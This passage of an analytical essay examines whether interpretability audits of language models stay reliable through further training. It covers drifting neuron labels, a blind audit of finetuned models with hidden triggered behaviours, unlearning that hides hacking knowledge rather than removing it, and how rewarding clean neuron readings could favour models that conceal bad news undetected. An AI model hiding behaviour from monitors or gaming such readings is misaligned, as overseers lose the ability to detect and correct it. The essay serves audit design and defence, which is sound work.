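Wilam also reports that each checkpoint's top neurons overlap with the previous checkpoint's by 82–85%, which would mean very little turnover. However, the paper gives the same statistic for untrained models, which have no previous checkpoint, so the figure may instead compare two readings of one checkpoint, which makes it weak evidence of low turnover. Wilam concludes that a list of neurons read at one checkpoint describes that checkpoint.

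A neuron can also keep its label while a detector built on it stops working. The model's overall response to "for" loops shrank to 52% of its original size during training. If one neuron's response shrank in proportion, from 4 to about 2.1, a detector with a threshold of 3 would no longer trigger, even though the neuron still responded to loops. The neurons that carried Python concepts became more important over the same training. Wilam found that switching them off raised the model's loss more than switching off random neurons did, by a median of 0.06 early in training and 0.40 at the end.

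These results come from a small model and concepts with exact definitions. A neuron for a less exact concept, such as "the user hasn't seen the bad news", might drift either more or less. If Cammarata is right about recursive generalisation, further training will leave many labels incomplete rather than false.

Finetuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, and there is some indirect evidence that neuron readings survive it. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the scores from Shone and Dunlap's blind audit. Claude Opus 5.5 investigated 58 finetuned models with hidden behaviours, three times each, without knowing what their training had been. (There were also ten clean models as controls.)

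| What the auditor could use | Share of audits it got right |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the main directions of change | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. This would be surprising if finetuning had scrambled what the neurons meant, and it fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that finetuning reuses existing functions. But steering contributed more to the improvement than the neuron readings did, and the same Claude model judged the answers. These models also differed from their originals only by small add-ons to the weights, a smaller change than months of further training.

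### Models trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of one subject without affecting its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public checkpoints trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

The usual check is a multiple-choice test. WMDP-cyber has 1,987 four-option questions about knowledge that could help with a cyberattack, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Infobae reports that the checkpoints' scores fell towards that level while their general performance held up, which looks like success.

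Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking it to pick a letter. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Both results can be true because a model asked who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* might choose among A, B, C and D almost at random and still give "Gabriel García Márquez" a higher probability than the other three names.

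The other nine checkpoints could still have the knowledge in a form that this comparison misses. A right answer might also come first partly because of its wording, so the most informative baseline would be a model that had never learned the material.

The neurons helped to explain what had happened. Shone and Dunlap compared each one with the same neuron before unlearning and found two patterns:

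- **Interference on the subject.** In the methods with the best results on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text and stayed weak on other text. Their output disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger.
- **Suppression near the output.** In four other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it towards the end. According to 凤凰网, neurons that had already been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times stronger with one method. The damage extended to other subjects.

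(None of this means that the models were pretending. The suppression is something that training did to them.)

In several checkpoints, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the lost answers rank first again, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. For two of the methods, undoing one overall shift in the model's internal state raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. These are the experiment's strongest results, because an answer that comes back after such a small change was probably still in the rest of the network.

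Earlier researchers had reached a similar view without looking at neurons. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on others that they couldn't have inferred from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) describes all existing unlearning techniques as easy to reverse.

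Removal is probably hard because facts share neurons. In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove 15 of the 18 facts they tested. When they interfered with the neurons behind the García Márquez answer, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead. They suspect that a method that deleted hazardous knowledge might do badly on today's tests because it would also damage harmless knowledge nearby. They suggest keeping the hazardous material separate from the start of training. Inc. Russia points out that the experiment shows only that these methods mostly failed to achieve complete removal in these models, not that complete removal is impossible. The experiment also didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

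The interfering neurons could mislead an auditor who relies on an old catalogue. If she looks up the neurons that are most active on cybersecurity text and finds that they are far stronger than before, she might conclude that the model is drawing on its knowledge of hacking, when those neurons are blocking the answer. A new label such as "cybersecurity" would be accurate but wouldn't correct her mistake. She would need to know what the neurons output, or switch them off and see what happens.

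The checkpoints also existed before Shone and Dunlap's neuron comparison, so nobody had trained them to pass it, which is largely why the comparison was informative.

### When training rewards a clean reading

Suppose a developer adds the neuron reading to the training objective, so that the model gets a lower reward when a neuron labelled "concealing information" is active. The argument against doing this has three premises.

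The developer wants a model that doesn't conceal information, and uses low activation in one labelled neuron as a proxy for that. The two go together in the models that the labeller studied, but they are different things.

If a developer trains a model to lower a neuron-based measure of dishonesty, a weight change that lowers the measure earns the same reward whether or not the model has become more honest. This kind of failure has already occurred with a behavioural measure, WMDP-cyber, where unlearning lowered the scores but left much of the knowledge in place.

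**Many internal arrangements give the same behaviour.** *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes two models trained to match the outputs of a third, which lacked a certain capability. One started from weights that already encoded the capability, and the other from random weights. The first relearned the capability quickly and the second slowly, so they differed internally even though their outputs matched.

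Together, these premises imply that training can produce a clean reading without changing the behaviour. The rest of the reward determines whether there is any incentive to do so. Suppose a model's task score rises from 10 to 12 when it conceals bad news, because users prefer good news, and it loses 3 points when the neuron is active.

| Model | Task score | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
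| Honest | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Conceals, neuron active | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Conceals, neuron quiet | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than concealment that the neuron detects, as the developer intended. But concealment that the neuron misses earns the most reward. If concealment didn't raise the task score, honesty would earn just as much and the problem would mostly disappear. So the penalty is least reliable when the rest of training rewards the bad behaviour, which is also when the developer most needs it.

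Training could end up in the bottom row, but the argument doesn't establish that it will. Training tends to make small changes to what the model already does, and for some behaviours the smallest change that improves the result may be to become honest. There is also a more encouraging precedent for using interpretability in training. In 2024, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reported that unlearning was more robust and had fewer side effects when researchers confined it to components with particular roles in recalling facts. But the researchers used interpretability to choose which parts of the model to train and didn't reward the model for a clean reading, so the result only partly answers the objection.

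A developer can also put pressure on a label by using it to choose which model to release, without adding it to the reward. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, an early commentary on Anthropic's dictionary features, said that checking for certain patterns as a safety test was useful but also "playing with fire". If a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with the same flaw, and each has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the developer releases that version, the audit has selected a flawed model that looks clean, even though no training run used the label's reading.

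Neurons, dictionary features and probes would probably fail in somewhat different ways when a model is trained further. Training acts directly on neurons, so it can change what a labelled neuron responds to, but the auditor knows to compare it with the same neuron in the earlier model. A dictionary stays fixed while the model changes, and it has no feature that could reveal activity it never learned to reconstruct. If the auditor trains a new dictionary, its features may not match the old ones. A fixed probe measures only one direction, but probes are the easiest of the three to repair if the auditor has kept her labelled examples. She can use them to train a new probe that picks up information the old one misses, provided that the information is still in the activations and the examples still show the behaviour.

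This comparison is based mostly on reasoning about how the tools work. None of the neuron studies discussed so far trained a model to keep its labelled neurons inactive and then checked which tools still worked. Such an experiment would need a measure of the bad behaviour that was not used in the training, since otherwise success and failure could look alike.

If someone trains a model to mislead an audit, the auditor can't count on the labels staying accurate. Researchers have shown that a model's internal readings can be made misleading while its behaviour stays the same. An auditor who receives finished weights from someone with a reason to deceive her therefore can't treat a clean reading as strong evidence that the model is safe.

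### Protecting the readings

The simplest precaution is to keep audit readings out of training. The developer then loses a training signal that might have helped make the model honest, which matters if the alternative methods are worse. The developer also has to keep the readings from the people who choose between versions of the model, or the selection problem returns. An outside auditor can't confirm either precaution from the finished model, so she needs access during training.

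If the developer optimises the model against the audit tools it knows about, it helps for the auditor to keep other tools secret. Neurons are poorly suited to this, because anyone with the weights has the same neurons and can label them. The auditor can still hide which neurons she watches, what text she uses and where she sets her thresholds. A private dictionary of features is easier to keep different from the developer's, since two dictionaries trained separately on the same model tend to have few features in common. A private probe requires only private examples. However, outsiders can't check a secret tool, and the auditor reveals more about it each time she explains why a model failed.

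The more direct remedy for ordinary drift is to relabel every checkpoint. At the earlier estimate of $75,000 per catalogue, doing this weekly for six months would cost about $2 million for Qwen3-32B. Auditors would usually do better to rerun the old tests on each checkpoint and relabel only the neurons whose scores have fallen. Dictionaries have the same problem. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* mentions that dictionary learning need happen only once per model, but for an auditor each checkpoint may count as a new model. Wilam points out that probes also need retraining at every checkpoint. Relabelling doesn't help much against training that targets the readings, because a neuron that no longer responds to concealment will get an accurate new label, and the auditor still won't know where the model now represents concealment.

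Finally, an auditor can require several independent tools to agree that a model is harmless before accepting it. If each of three tools misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). Requiring agreement also produces more false alarms. If each tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless models, about 3% of harmless models will need further investigation.

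It is difficult to find tools that fail independently. Suppose three tools each miss 20% of cases, and half of each tool's misses have a common cause, so that all three fail together in 10% of cases. The combined miss rate is then a little over 10%, and adding more tools of the same kind barely lowers it. Neuron labels, dictionary features and probes all rely on the same activations, and some dictionary features nearly copy single neurons, so agreement between neurons and features is weaker evidence than it appears. An auditor would gain more by combining one of these tools with a search of the training data, or with behavioural tests that the developer hasn't seen.
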